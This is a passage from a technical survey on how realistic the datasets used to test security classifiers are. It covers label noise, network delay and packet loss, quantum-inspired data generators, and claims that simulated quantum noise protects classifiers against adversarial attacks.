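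Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, found that human labelling errors could do more harm than synthetic ones. They asked three paid workers to label each of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority vote was wrong for 9% of pictures. Wei and colleagues also made a set with 40% errors by choosing a wrong label wherever any worker had given one. They then generated synthetic errors with the same confusion rates between classes. At the 40% error rate, ordinary training reached 77.7% accuracy with human errors and 86.7% with synthetic ones. However, one correction method did 1.6 points better with human errors, and the differences were small for CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes.

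The opposite findings probably reflect different comparisons. Jiang and colleagues compared label errors from the web with uniformly random label flips, and many of their mislabeled pictures showed things outside the list of classes. Wei and colleagues used the same pictures for both kinds of noise and matched the confusion rates, so only the choice of which pictures were mislabeled differed. Neither real nor synthetic label noise is always more harmful.

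Recent benchmarks are designed to imitate this dependence on the picture. *FNBench* (2025) tests methods separately on synthetic flips, human mistakes and errors from automatic collection. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) points out that a common way to make errors depend on the picture uses randomly chosen directions, which may not resemble an expert's mistakes, and bases the errors on a model's uncertainty instead.

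Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, show how much the pattern can matter at a fixed error rate. They degraded pictures with blur, noise or other changes, asked four classifiers to label the results, and took each training label from one classifier at random. They compared this with an older benchmark in which imperfect classifiers label the original pictures. In both cases below, networks trained on the original pictures with the faulty labels:

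| Accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures | Older benchmark, 47.8% wrong | Labels from pictures with Gaussian noise, 49.2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.3% | 60.6% |
| Co-Teaching | 65.8% | 44.9% |
| DivideMix | 57.8% | 45.8% |

Co-Teaching trains two networks that pass each other the examples with the lowest loss, assuming that wrong labels produce a high loss. In the newer data, the noise had made many different pictures look like frogs, so the wrong labels followed a pattern that a network could easily learn. A method that slightly beat ordinary training on one benchmark lost to it by almost 16 points on the other. The benchmarks gave similar results at error rates of 10% to 20%.

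One caution is that the labels in both benchmarks come from classifiers, not people. The DivideMix figures also deserve less weight, because the method trailed ordinary training by 15 points even with 11% of labels wrong, while Wei and colleagues reached 92.6% accuracy with it when people had mislabeled 40% of the examples.

None of these experiments tested poisoning, but they suggest that random label flips are a poor imitation of an attacker in tests of poisoning defences. If 5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels are wrong at random, about 28 of its 5,000 trucks are labelled "car". An attacker with the same 2,500 wrong labels could mislabel half the trucks. A defence that removes high-loss examples may work well on scattered flips but fail when the wrong labels form a pattern.

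The other problem is a lack of accidental labelling errors, without which a test can't show whether a defence distinguishes them from poison. Suppose a defence removes 90% of wrong labels, whatever their cause, and no correct ones. If 1% of the labels are poisoned and the rest are correct, everything it removes is poison. If people have also mislabelled 9% of the data, only one removed example in ten is poison, and the operator can no longer tell from the removals whether an attack took place.

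### Delay and packet loss

Network test beds can lack noise by default. Verkerken and colleagues' sample configuration for their traffic generator sets delay, jitter (variation in delay), packet loss, corruption and duplication to zero, and no other traffic competes for the link. A researcher who changes these settings has to know which values are realistic.

A fixed delay makes small timing differences look more informative than they are. Suppose attack flows last 10 milliseconds on average and harmless flows 12, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A detector that flags flows shorter than 11 milliseconds is right 97.7% of the time. If the network adds variation with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds, accuracy falls to about 58%. An attacker can also easily evade the laboratory detector, since waiting 2 milliseconds longer cuts the detection rate from 97.7% to 2.3%.

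A test without packet loss has no retransmissions and no connections that fail because of missing packets. Retransmissions change a flow's packet count, byte count and duration. If a network loses 1% of packets independently, about 18% of flows with 20 packets lose at least one. If the same losses come in bursts of five, about 5% of flows are affected, but each loses more packets. A tester who sets only the average loss rate can therefore simulate the right amount of loss but misrepresent how losses cluster over time.

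A detector can also use noise to identify attacks when a tester adds generated attacks to harmless traffic from elsewhere. If the harmless traffic comes from a busy network and the attacks from one that loses no packets, every flow with a retransmission in the dataset is harmless. A detector could learn that rule, and an attacker could exploit it by sending some packets twice. Too much noise is no better, as the retransmissions in Bot-IoT showed. Realistic packet loss also doesn't make the attacks themselves more varied, since floods that all request the same web page would still request it.

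Traffic still varies when the noise is set to zero. Verkerken and colleagues ran four activities 100 times each and found that the output differed between runs. They also found that, for detection purposes, their generated flows were equivalent to flows from a real smart-home network. But these comparisons don't measure how a detector's score changes as delay and loss increase. A direct test would be to run the same attacks at 0%, 1% and 3% loss, train a detector on one set, and test it on the others.

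## Datasets built with or inspired by quantum mechanics

Quantum computers are still small and error-prone, so researchers who test whether quantum classifiers resist attacks mostly shrink ordinary data, relabel it, or use artificial quantum states. Others use the mathematics of quantum states to build data generators that run on ordinary computers. Each of these methods can bias the data in its own way.

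### Qubits, measurement and encoding

A qubit is the basic unit of a quantum computer. Its state consists of two amplitudes, α for the outcome 0 and β for the outcome 1. These numbers may be negative or complex. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², so |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measurement destroys the original state, so estimating the probabilities requires measuring many qubits prepared in the same state.

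A group of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n zeros and ones. Ten qubits have 1,024 amplitudes and 20 have about a million, few enough for an ordinary computer to store and simulate. Qubits are entangled if describing each one separately can't fully describe the group. A quantum classifier applies a circuit, a sequence of operations that changes the amplitudes, then measures one or more qubits and turns the result into a label.

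Ordinary data first need an encoding, a rule that turns them into a quantum state. Two are common:

- Angle encoding uses one qubit per number. In the version used by Liao, Convy and colleagues (2021), in *Robust in Practice*, a pixel value u between 0 and 1 becomes a qubit with amplitudes cos(πu/2) and sin(πu/2).
- Amplitude encoding uses the numbers themselves as amplitudes, after scaling them so that their squares add up to 1.

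A picture of 28 by 28 pixels needs 784 qubits with angle encoding but only 10 with amplitude encoding. However, the scaling in amplitude encoding discards the overall size of the input, so a network flow with every feature doubled gets the same state as the original. Cosine similarity, the measure Flood and colleagues used for repetitive traffic, also ignores overall size. If a flood differs from an ordinary download mainly in scale, amplitude encoding removes much of the difference before classification begins.

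A perturbation budget for quantum states needs a measure of distance. One such measure, trace distance, is the largest difference between two states in the probability of any measurement outcome. It ranges from 0 for identical states to 1 for states that a measurement can always tell apart.

### Ordinary data shrunk to fit

*Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the most significant studies of attacks on quantum models and of defences. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, appears in 17 of the 27 attack entries and 12 of the 21 defence entries. Malware data appear in two entries and network traffic in none. Where the tables give a number of qubits, it never exceeds 20.

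Researchers usually simplify images of digits to fit them into so few qubits. In *Better than classical?*, Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024) examined 15 randomly selected papers that test quantum models on MNIST. More than half shrank the images or reduced them to a few summary numbers, and most of the others used an ordinary neural network layer to do the reduction. Only four tested whether models could distinguish all ten digits.

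Simplifying MNIST can make the task much easier or much harder. A linear classifier can tell 0 from 1 with almost 100% accuracy, so a high score on that pair is weak evidence of a quantum model's ability. Telling 3 from 5 becomes harder when each image is reduced to two numbers, because the classes then overlap. Decades of published MNIST results no longer provide a baseline for either task.

Shrinking images also creates duplicates. Bowles and colleagues cite a finding by Bausch that, at 4 by 4 pixels, 70% of the test images also occur in the training set. A model that memorised its training images and guessed the rest would score 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 85% on a two-class test, if repeated images kept their labels. A model that scored 95% could be classifying only 83% of the new images correctly. Randomly splitting network flows from one attack campaign causes a similar problem, but here the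 duplicates come from preprocessing. An attack test on such data also starts mostly from inputs that were in the training set.

Shrinking the images also changes what the perturbation budget means. Suppose each pixel of the 4 by 4 picture is the average of a block of 49 original pixels. Changing one small pixel by 0.1 then corresponds to changing all 49 original pixels by 0.1. If ε limits the total size of the change, measured as before, the original change is seven times as large as the shrunken one. For a linear classifier with equal weights, the advantage of an attack over random noise of the same size also drops, from √784 = 28 to √16 = 4. So a robustness score on shrunken digits can't replace one on full-size digits, even at the same ε.

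Shrinking images to fit quantum hardware may account for part of a quantum model's apparent robustness to attack. Razavi-Far and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ren and colleagues reduced medical scans to 16 by 16 pixels, mainly because of the limits of their 10-qubit processor. Razavi-Far's group suggests that this may also have removed the fine detail where adversarial changes are often found. They compare the reduction to JPEG compression, which in another study raised an ordinary network's accuracy under a simple attack from 29% to 80%. Researchers later broke JPEG compression and other defences. A fair comparison would give an ordinary classifier the same shrunken images and attack both models.

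Comparisons of accuracy alone suggest caution. Bowles and colleagues tested 12 influential quantum models on up to 160 datasets, generated from six tasks with an adjustable number of features or level of difficulty. Standard classical models did better overall. Removing entanglement from a quantum model often left its accuracy unchanged or improved it, so what the model had learned apparently did not depend on entanglement. Almost all the quantum models did particularly badly on the task the researchers considered simplest, in which a flat boundary separates the classes. The researchers did not attack the models, and their largest simulation had 18 qubits.

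These results contrast with the wider literature. Bowles and colleagues examined 55 papers on quantum machine learning whose title or abstract mentioned one method outperforming another. About 40% reported a quantum model beating an ordinary one, and three papers reported the opposite. Selective publication could produce much of this imbalance even if every reported result were accurate. In their simulation, quantum models average 55% accuracy and ordinary models 65%, but if each researcher tries 20 quantum models and publishes the best, the published quantum average is 74%. Choosing among datasets can have a similar effect. In a deliberately constructed example, a slight rearrangement of the data raised one quantum model's test accuracy from 53% to 100%.

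Data from quantum physics can also be too easy to classify. A common example is the lowest-energy state of a chain of tiny magnets, labelled by which of two phases the chain is in. In the simplest such model, an external field competes with the tendency of neighbouring magnets to line up. The average direction of a single magnet follows the strength of the field, so a threshold on that one number can separate the phases. Bermejo and colleagues reported in 2024 that quantum convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring qubits in stages, had commonly been tested on "locally easy" data like this.

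Some tasks require the whole state. For example, if the label is 1 when an odd number of the n bits are 1, and all strings are equally likely, any n − 1 of the bits give no information about the label. High accuracy on data that can be classified from local features does not show that a model could learn such a pattern. LUCID's developers had a similar problem with CIC-IDS2017, where the size of the reply made packet-by-packet detail unnecessary. A local feature in quantum data may be a real physical property rather than an artefact, but it still makes the dataset a poor test of a model's quantum parts.

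### Labels chosen by a quantum circuit

Huang and colleagues (2021) went in the other direction and constructed labels that favour a quantum model. TensorFlow's *Quantum data*, a tutorial based on their work, carries out the construction on small pictures of clothing:

1. Take pictures of T-shirts and dresses, reduce each to 10 numbers, and keep 1,000 for training and 200 for testing.
2. Apply random rotations to 11 qubits, then use the 10 numbers to set the strength of the interactions between neighbouring qubits.
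3. Compute the average result of measuring each qubit in three directions, which gives 33 new numbers per picture.
4. Discard the original labels and choose new ones that are simple in terms of the 33 numbers but complicated in terms of the original 10.
5. Flip about 5% of the new labels at random.

The fourth step uses two tables of similarities between pictures, K_C computed from the original numbers and K_Q from the quantum ones. For a list of labels y, the quantity yᵀK⁻¹y is small when similar pictures tend to have similar labels. The construction looks for the y that makes this quantity as large as possible for K_C relative to K_Q. Before any adjustments, the largest achievable ratio is g², where

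g = √‖ √K_Q · K_C⁻¹ · √K_Q ‖

and the double bars stand for the largest eigenvalue. The solution is a list of ordinary numbers, so the tutorial gives one label to the pictures above the median and the other label to the rest.

Two small neural networks then learn the new labels, one from the original 10 numbers and one from the 33 quantum ones. Both typically exceed 90% accuracy in training, but only the network trained on the 33 numbers does well on new pictures.

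Under the definition used for network data, this is a deliberate hidden bias. The 33 numbers predict the label because the experimenter used them to choose the labels. They would have no such advantage in telling real T-shirts from real dresses. The winning model is an ordinary neural network that receives features from a simulated circuit. With 11 qubits, anyone could compute the same features on a laptop, so the experiment compares access to features more than types of computer.

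An attack test on these data would be easy to misread. The network with the original numbers already does poorly on new pictures, so the quantum version could score higher on robustness before any attack, even if it were very easy to fool.

The construction proves that a dataset can be easy for a quantum method and hard for particular ordinary ones. It can also be used to check a new quantum model, since a model that fails on labels designed for it is unlikely to succeed elsewhere. According to TensorFlow, today's quantum models are very unlikely to beat ordinary ones on ordinary data, and data from a circuit that is hard to simulate are not necessarily hard to learn.

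### Random states and concentration of measure

Theoretical work on attacks often assumes that the classifier's inputs are Haar-random, meaning that they are drawn uniformly from all possible quantum states.

Nearly all points sampled uniformly from a high-dimensional sphere lie very close to its equator. On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.58 in three dimensions but 0.03 in 1,024. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates. The same holds for an equator drawn in any other direction. More generally, most points lie close to any boundary that divides the sphere into two halves, whatever its shape. This effect, called concentration of measure, is also why a small change to every coordinate defeated the averaging classifier on the high-dimensional cube.

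The effect appears in a simple quantum classifier that labels a state by whether its first qubit is more likely to give 0 or 1. Over random states of n qubits, the probability of 0 averages ½, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√(2ⁿ + 1)), which is about 0.016 for 10 qubits and 0.0005 for 20. An attacker can flip the label by pushing the probability past ½, which takes a change in the state of about the same size as the standard deviation.

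Liu and Wittek (2019), in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations*, extended this to every classifier that makes some mistakes without an attack. Their argument uses no other details of the classifier. Because of concentration of measure, expanding the set of misclassified states by a small distance makes it cover more than half of all states, and expanding it by another small distance makes it cover nearly all of them. Almost every correctly classified state is therefore close to a misclassified one.

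Liu and Wittek measure distance between the circuits that prepare the states, as the square root of the summed squared differences between the entries of their matrices. In the more careful form that Liao and colleagues give, a classifier can withstand attacks of size ε on at least a share γ of random inputs only if

ε ≤ (2/√d) · [ √ln(√2/μ) + √ln(√2/γ) ]

where d = 2ⁿ and μ is the share of inputs misclassified without an attack. With μ = 1% and γ = 50%, the limit is 0.20 for 10 qubits and 0.006 for 20. Two randomly chosen circuits are typically about 45 apart for 10 qubits and 1,448 apart for 20.

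Liu and Wittek convert the limit on circuits into an even more pessimistic one on states, concluding that the tolerated change shrinks as 1/2ⁿ. Liao and colleagues reuse the conversion, and later reviews repeat the figure. However, one inequality in the conversion appears to be reversed. The squared distance between two circuits is a sum of d squares, only one of which is the squared distance between the two prepared states. The state distance is thus at most the circuit distance, which gives 1/√(2ⁿ) instead of 1/2ⁿ. The published conversion in effect assumes that the sum is at least d times that single square, which need not be true.

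Results for the one-qubit classifier confirm the problem. For 20 qubits, half of all random states survive every attack that moves them by a trace distance of less than about 0.0003, whereas the published bound for states would give a limit near 0.000005. After the correction, robustness still shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits, but the exponent is half as large. Liu and Wittek also estimate that checking states for tampering takes d⁴ copies or more, ignoring constants. With the corrected scaling, their argument gives d². For 10 qubits, that is about a million copies instead of a trillion.

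Liao and colleagues object that nobody classifies random states. States that encode pictures are a vanishingly small part of all possible states, so a statement that is true for nearly all states can be false for every state that encodes a picture. They consider pictures made by a smooth generator, which turns a list of normally distributed random numbers into a picture so that small changes in the numbers produce limited changes in the picture. For these pictures, under angle encoding, the limit on the tolerated change shrinks only as 1/√n.

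| Number of qubits | Random states, as published: 1/2ⁿ | Random states, corrected: 1/√(2ⁿ) | Image-like states: 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.031 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 0.00098 | 0.22 |
| Reduction from 10 to 20 | 1,024 times | 32 times | 1.4 times |

These figures ignore constants, so only the trend within each column is meaningful. A test on random states would make a large quantum classifier look very fragile, whichever of the first two columns is right.

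The 1/√n result depends on an assumption about pictures. If an attacker spreads a total change S evenly over n pixels, the trace distance between the original and altered states is

√(1 − cos²ⁿ(πS/2n)) ≈ πS / (2√n)

The trace distance falls as n grows only if S stays fixed when pictures gain pixels. If every pixel may change by 8/255 instead, S grows with the picture and the distance rises, from 0.15 for 10 pixels to 0.22 for 20 and 0.92 for 784. Researchers therefore have to state whether the attacker in a test edits the picture before encoding or the quantum state afterwards. Liao and colleagues analyse the second case and note that the first is an ordinary attack on ordinary data.

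Their result also doesn't guarantee robustness, because it is an upper limit and a real classifier may fail at much smaller changes. They report that some ordinary networks were one or two orders of magnitude less robust than a similar limit allowed. They do establish that the exponential argument doesn't apply to this kind of data.

Experiments on particular datasets show that quantum classifiers are still easy to fool. West, Tsang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning*, review a simulation by Lu and colleagues in which attacks reduced accuracy on the digits 1 and 9 to zero, although the altered states stayed similar to the originals. In an experiment by Ren and colleagues, a classifier of physical phases correctly classified every unaltered state but only 25% of the attacked ones. These classifiers were small, so their failures don't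 show how robustness changes with the number of qubits, which is why West and colleagues call for thorough tests on common datasets.

### Generators that borrow quantum mathematics

A quantum-inspired generator needs no quantum computer. The most common kind is a Born machine, which stores a number ψ(x) for every possible record x and generates the record with probability

p(x) = |ψ(x)|²

after scaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the rule for measuring qubits, applied to the fields of a table.

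Storing ψ(x) for every record is impossible when there are many fields, so researchers usually compute it with a matrix product state. This is a chain with one part per field. For each value that a field can take, its part holds a small matrix, and the generator multiplies the matrices for a record:

ψ(x₁, …, xₙ) = A₁[x₁] · A₂[x₂] · … · Aₙ[xₙ]

The first matrix is a single row and the last is a single column, so the product is one number. The others are χ × χ, where χ is the bond dimension, the size of the links between neighbouring parts. For n fields that each take one of v values, the model stores roughly n·v·χ² numbers instead of vⁿ.

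The links also restrict what the generator can reproduce. Cut the chain in the middle, and ψ becomes a sum of χ terms, each the product of a number for the left half and a number for the right:

ψ(left, right) = L₁·R₁ + L₂·R₂ + … + L_χ·R_χ

The effect is easiest to follow in a simpler model, also used in *Application of quantum-inspired generative models to small molecular datasets* (Moussa, Wang and colleagues, 2023), where all the numbers are non-negative and the sum is the probability. That model works as if it first picked one of χ hidden options and then generated each half independently. Only that choice links the halves, so one can reveal at most log₂ χ bits about the other. This argument doesn't work for a Born machine, because squaring the sum mixes the terms, but a theorem of quantum information theory called Holevo's bound gives the same limit. It states that measuring a system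 with χ dimensions reveals at most log₂ χ bits about how it was prepared.

Consider records with two 8-bit fields that are always equal, with all 256 values equally common. Each field determines the other, so the two share 8 bits of information. A generator with χ = 16 can carry only 4 bits across the link. It can keep the fields equal by producing only 16 of the 256 values. If it keeps all 256 values equally common, the fields can match in at most 16/256, or one in 16, of the records. With this ordering, exact reproduction requires χ = 256.

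However, the χ required depends heavily on the order of the chain. If the designer splits both fields into bits and places each bit beside its copy, each link carries at most one bit and χ = 2 is enough. This works when the designer knows which fields are related. Network records have many such relations, some larger than in this example. A DNS reply, for instance, repeats the request's 16-bit identifier, so a generator that kept the two identifiers whole would need χ = 65,536.

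Most published tests have compared generated records with ordinary tables rather than security data. Moreno R., Fentaw and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation and Differential Privacy using Tensor Networks' Matrix Product States*, trained a Born machine on 48,842 US census records. On scales where 1 is a perfect match, single columns all scored about 0.99 or higher, while pairs of categorical columns scored 0.86. The model therefore reproduced individual fields better than the relations between them. This is consistent with the limit on shared information but doesn't prove that the limit was the cause.

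When tested on real census records, classifiers trained on the generated records did nearly as well as those trained on real data, and better than those trained on the output of three standard neural generators. Seven of the ten authors work for Multiverse Computing, a company that sells quantum-inspired software. The version with privacy protection limits how much any one record can influence training. Moreno R. and colleagues suggest that some classifiers may have done worse on its output because this limit reduces the influence of outliers. Reducing their influence would be a serious drawback if the outliers were attacks.

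Moussa and colleagues used quantum-inspired models with χ set to 2, 3 or 5 to generate molecules written as strings of letters. Even at χ = 5, a link can carry only 2.3 bits, while one letter from the larger dataset's 33-letter alphabet can carry about 5. The ranking of generators, like that of defences, depended on the data. A standard neural generator matched the larger dataset better, but the quantum-inspired models came closer on a set of 516 antioxidants.

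### What this means for security data

Claims about quantum generators in security go beyond this evidence. Sai, Goyal and colleagues (2025) write in *Quantum Machine Learning for Cybersecurity* that quantum generative models can create high-fidelity attack simulations for training exercises, but they leave empirical deployments to future work. Razavi-Far and colleagues treat quantum-inspired attacks and defences as a separate field and say there is little research in it.

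None of the studies described here compares how well the same attack works on quantum-inspired data and on operational data. Moreno R. and colleagues used census records, Moussa and colleagues used molecules, and neither group attacked a model trained on its output. The claim that a small bond dimension could distort a security test is therefore inferred from the mathematics rather than from experiments.

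Suppose a tester generates harmless traffic with the χ = 16 model and adds recorded attacks, and that the two 8-bit fields are always equal in real traffic, both harmless and malicious. In the dataset, the fields match in every attack but in at most one in 16 harmless records, so the dataset ratio for a match is at least 16, although the target ratio is 1. In the test, a detector that flags every match catches all the attacks and raises false alarms on at most about 6% of harmless records. On a real network, it would flag everything. If the tester generated both classes with the same model, this cue might disappear, but neither class would reproduce the equality found in real traffic.

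Even a generator with a bond dimension large enough to reproduce NSL-KDD perfectly would copy the faults that the dataset inherited from the DARPA simulation.

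## Simulated quantum noise and the claim that noise protects

Quantum computers make frequent errors, so a security test in a noise-free simulator does not match any existing machine. Researchers therefore add simulated errors to their tests, and some argue that these errors make a classifier harder to attack. Whether they do depends on the kind of noise, where in the circuit it acts, and how the test measures robustness.

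### How simulators imitate hardware errors

The simplest model is depolarising noise. At strength p, it turns a state ρ into

(1 − p) · ρ + p · (completely random state)

At p = 0 nothing changes, and at p = 1 no information about the input is left. The definition of p varies between papers. Tscharke and colleagues define p as the total probability that a qubit undergoes one of three standard errors. This noise is equivalent to mixing the qubit with a random state at strength 4p/3.

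Amplitude damping simulates energy loss. A qubit in state 1 drops to 0 with probability γ, while a qubit in state 0 stays there, so the noise makes 0 more likely. Suppose a classifier chooses the more likely outcome and would measure 1 with probability 0.55. Damping of γ = 0.1 just before the measurement lowers this probability to 0.495 and changes the label from 1 to 0.

Readout error happens when the equipment reports the wrong outcome. It can also be lopsided. On the processor described by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor*, the equipment reported a 0 correctly about 95.8% of the time and a 1 about 89.3% of the time. Without correction, a qubit with those rates needs a true probability of about 0.54 for 1 before the equipment reports 1 more often than 0. (Zhang and colleagues did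 correct for this.)

Some errors are systematic, as when a badly calibrated machine rotates a qubit slightly too far every time. Tscharke and colleagues simulated more than 500 noisy versions of their anomaly detector and found that it was robust to depolarising noise, while miscalibration and amplitude damping did the most damage. Testing with only depolarising noise would have missed the most damaging errors.

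Researchers can also copy a noise model from a real device. Qiskit, a widely used quantum programming framework, supplies "fake backends", simulators whose error rates come from a snapshot of a particular machine. The rates are realistic when the snapshot is taken, but machines drift. Zhang and colleagues report that the properties of both the qubits and the control electronics change enough to limit how long a calibration can take. In *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning*, Guan and Ying (2026) list calibration drift and changes over time among the effects that their simulator-based checking tool still has to account for.

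Noise simulations also often omit interference between qubits. A signal meant for one qubit can disturb another, and neighbouring qubits can affect each other, but a model that gives every operation its own independent error includes neither effect. Zhang and colleagues tuned their qubits' frequencies to limit such interference. The average error of a two-qubit operation was 1.91% when they ran operations singly, and 1.99% and 1.90% in two patterns of simultaneous operations. Interference therefore added little to the average error on this device, although an average can't show whether errors tend to affect several qubits together.

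### The proof that noise protects

Du, Hsieh and colleagues argued in *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries* (2020; journal version 2021) that depolarising noise gives a classifier a guarantee against every attack up to a certain size, and that the guarantee improves as the noise increases.

Their proof borrows an idea from differential privacy, which limits how much a small change in the input can change the probability of any output. For a classifier with two classes that measures one qubit, take two input states at trace distance τ. With noise of strength p, the scores of the two states differ by at most a factor of

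F = 1 + 2τ(1 − p)/p

An attack of size τ can therefore divide the winning class's score by at most F and multiply the other class's by at most F. If the winning score is more than F² times the other, the label can't change. More noise makes F smaller.

The proof assumes the depolarising noise acts on all qubits together, and its basic version assumes the tester knows the scores exactly. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a classifier that fails it may still withstand the attack.

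However, the same assumptions imply that the noise provides no protection. Let yₖ be the noise-free score of class k out of K classes. The noisy score is

ỹₖ = (1 − p) · yₖ + p/K

Subtracting the scores of any two classes a and b gives

ỹₐ − ỹ_b = (1 − p) · (yₐ − y_b)

As long as p is below 1, the noise shrinks every gap between scores by the same factor, so the class with the highest score stays the same. Du and colleagues prove this to show that noise doesn't harm accuracy, but it also holds for attacked inputs. Any attack that fools the noise-free classifier also fools the noisy one, and the smallest successful attack is the same size for both.

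The guarantee improves with noise because the proof is loose when there is little noise. Du and colleagues' example is a flower from the Iris dataset, a small classic collection of petal and sepal measurements, which gets a noise-free score of 0.589 for the correct class. Trace distance limits how far any outcome's probability can move, so without noise the label is already safe against every attack smaller than 0.589 − 0.5 = 0.089. Putting the same flower into the noise-based proof gives:

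| Noise strength p | Largest attack covered by the noise-based proof |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.047 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 |
| 0.99 | 0.088 |

As the noise grows, the guarantee rises towards 0.089, the value available without noise. Du and colleagues' simulated attacks fit this reading. At p = 0.5, the label stayed the same under an attack limited to 0.02 but changed under one limited to 0.2.

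They also present it as an advantage that their bound doesn't depend on the details of the classifier, unlike the best comparable bound for ordinary models. The simpler noise-free argument doesn't depend on those details either.

### Limited measurements and noise inside the circuit

A real machine estimates each score from a finite number of measurements, and noise makes small gaps harder to detect. With 50 measurements, the noise-free flower gets the wrong label about 10% of the time by chance. At p = 0.5 its score falls to 0.545, and the chance of a wrong label rises to about 26%. Keeping the original reliability requires 1/(1 − p)² times as many measurements, or 4 times as many at p = 0.5 and 100 times at p = 0.9.

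Du and colleagues saw this effect. After the smaller attack, the flower's exact score was 0.530, which still gives the correct label, but an estimate from 50 measurements was 0.443, which gave the wrong one. With that exact score and only 50 measurements, chance alone would produce a wrong label about a third of the time. Estimates from 500 and 5,000 measurements gave the correct label.

Limited measurements also make it harder for an attacker to estimate gradients on the noisy machine. A weak attack may fail for this reason even though the nearest misclassified input is no farther away, an effect known as gradient masking. An attacker who takes more measurements, or who works out the attack on a noise-free copy of the classifier, avoids this problem. Tscharke and colleagues designed their attacks on noise-free detectors and then applied them to noisy ones. They found no clear benefit from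 noise, and if anything their test overstates its protection, because an attacker who allowed for the noise could do at least as well.

Noise inside the circuit can change the label even with exact scores. Real errors mostly affect one or two qubits, so their position in the circuit can matter. It would not matter if every error affected all the qubits together, because the circuit's operations leave a completely random state unchanged. Suppose a classifier chooses a label from the sign of a sum of two terms, 0.30 from a single qubit and −0.35 from a joint property of two qubits, which gives −0.05. Depolarising noise of strength 0.2 on each qubit multiplies the first term by 0.8 and the second by 0.8², because an error on either qubit spoils the joint property. The sum becomes 0.240 − 0.224 = +0.016, so the label changes.

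Noise of this kind moves the boundary between classes, so some inputs are farther from being misclassified and others are closer. Training on a noisy machine also produces a different classifier than training on a noiseless one. Noise could therefore raise or lower robustness in a particular case, and only an experiment can show which.

### Five attacks under simulated noise

In *SoK: Critical Evaluation of Quantum Machine Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues (2025) combined a survey with such experiments. SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a common label for surveys in security research. They trained nine-qubit classifiers on MNIST digits and on AZ-Class, a dataset of Android malware in 23 classes. They varied the encoding and used circuits of 2, 5, 10 and 50 layers. They trained the classifiers without noise, then tested them both without noise and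 with depolarising noise of strength 0.01 on each operation.

The noise did great damage before anyone attacked:

| Encoding and depth | Digits: no noise | Digits: noise | Malware: no noise | Malware: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle, 2 layers | 66.0% | 59.2% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
| Angle, 10 layers | 83.6% | 23.6% | 54.8% | 4.9% |
| Amplitude, 2 layers | 50.7% | 9.9% | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Amplitude, 50 layers | 92.6% | 9.7% | 67.0% | 4.8% |

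Guessing would score about 10% on the digits and 4% on the malware. A 50-layer circuit with just one operation per qubit per layer has 450 operations, so if each operation has a 1% chance of error, the circuit has only about a 1% chance of running without one. Amplitude encoding fails even with two layers, probably because preparing the input state itself takes a long circuit.

These classifiers also pass the quantum measurements to an ordinary neural network layer, which normally adds a fixed offset to each class's score. Noise shrinks the measurements but not the offsets, so as noise increases, the classifier tends to give every input the same label. The proof that uniform noise preserves the label doesn't cover this common design.

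Nowmi and colleagues ran five kinds of attack: random label flips, a poisoning attack called QUID, two backdoors, and evasion by gradient methods. They mostly report relative accuracy, the accuracy under attack divided by the accuracy without it. This ratio can mislead when noise has already ruined the classifier. Under noise, a ten-layer malware classifier trained with half its labels flipped had a relative accuracy of 3.33, because its accuracy was about 16% and the unpoisoned version's was 4.9%. Nowmi and colleagues warn that such ratios do not indicate robustness.

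The same caution applies to their most favourable result for noise. QUID compares the encoded quantum states and gives each poisoned example the label of the most distant class. For amplitude encoding with half the labels poisoned, noise raised relative accuracy, and Nowmi and colleagues describe the noise as a natural defence. For two-layer classifiers on the malware data, relative accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.59. But the unpoisoned classifiers scored 34.3% without noise and 7.5% with it, so noise lowered accuracy under attack from about 7% to about 4%, which is no better than guessing. With angle encoding, noise made little difference to QUID's effect at that level of poisoning.

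Noise affected one backdoor attack even less. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses it to design a trigger, and adds the trigger to some training examples without changing their labels. With amplitude encoding, ten layers and 30% of the target class poisoned, the trigger worked on 96.7% of malware inputs without noise and 96.4% with it. At 50 layers, noise cut the trigger's success rate from 99.3% to 4.4%, but the classifier no longer worked either. In one case noise helped the attacker, raising the trigger's success rate from 10.0% to 91.4% on digits with angle encoding, two layers and 10% poisoning.

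Nowmi and colleagues call noise "an asymmetric and unreliable passive defense", and their data support at least that claim. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and they used one noise model at one strength, so the exact effects may differ on a real device.

### A toy dataset on three simulated devices

Maußner and Reers (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Fake Quantum Simulators*, used noise models copied from devices instead. Their images come from the plus-minus dataset, which Wendlinger, Tscharke and Debus (2024) introduced in *A Comparative Analysis of Adversarial Robustness for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning*. The dataset contains 1,000 training and 200 test images of 16 by 16 pixels, in four equally common classes: a minus, a plus, and two shapes that look like an incomplete plus. Small rotations, blur and varying bar thickness add variety.

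Wendlinger and colleagues designed the dataset so that people could interpret attacks on it. If an attack adds a faint vertical bar to a minus sign, it is moving the image towards a real plus sign, whereas scattered specks have no such meaning. All their models, quantum and classical, reached nearly perfect accuracy on the task, which they call "unsurprisingly easy". The dataset suits their purpose well, but it wasn't meant to show how secure a classifier would be in use.

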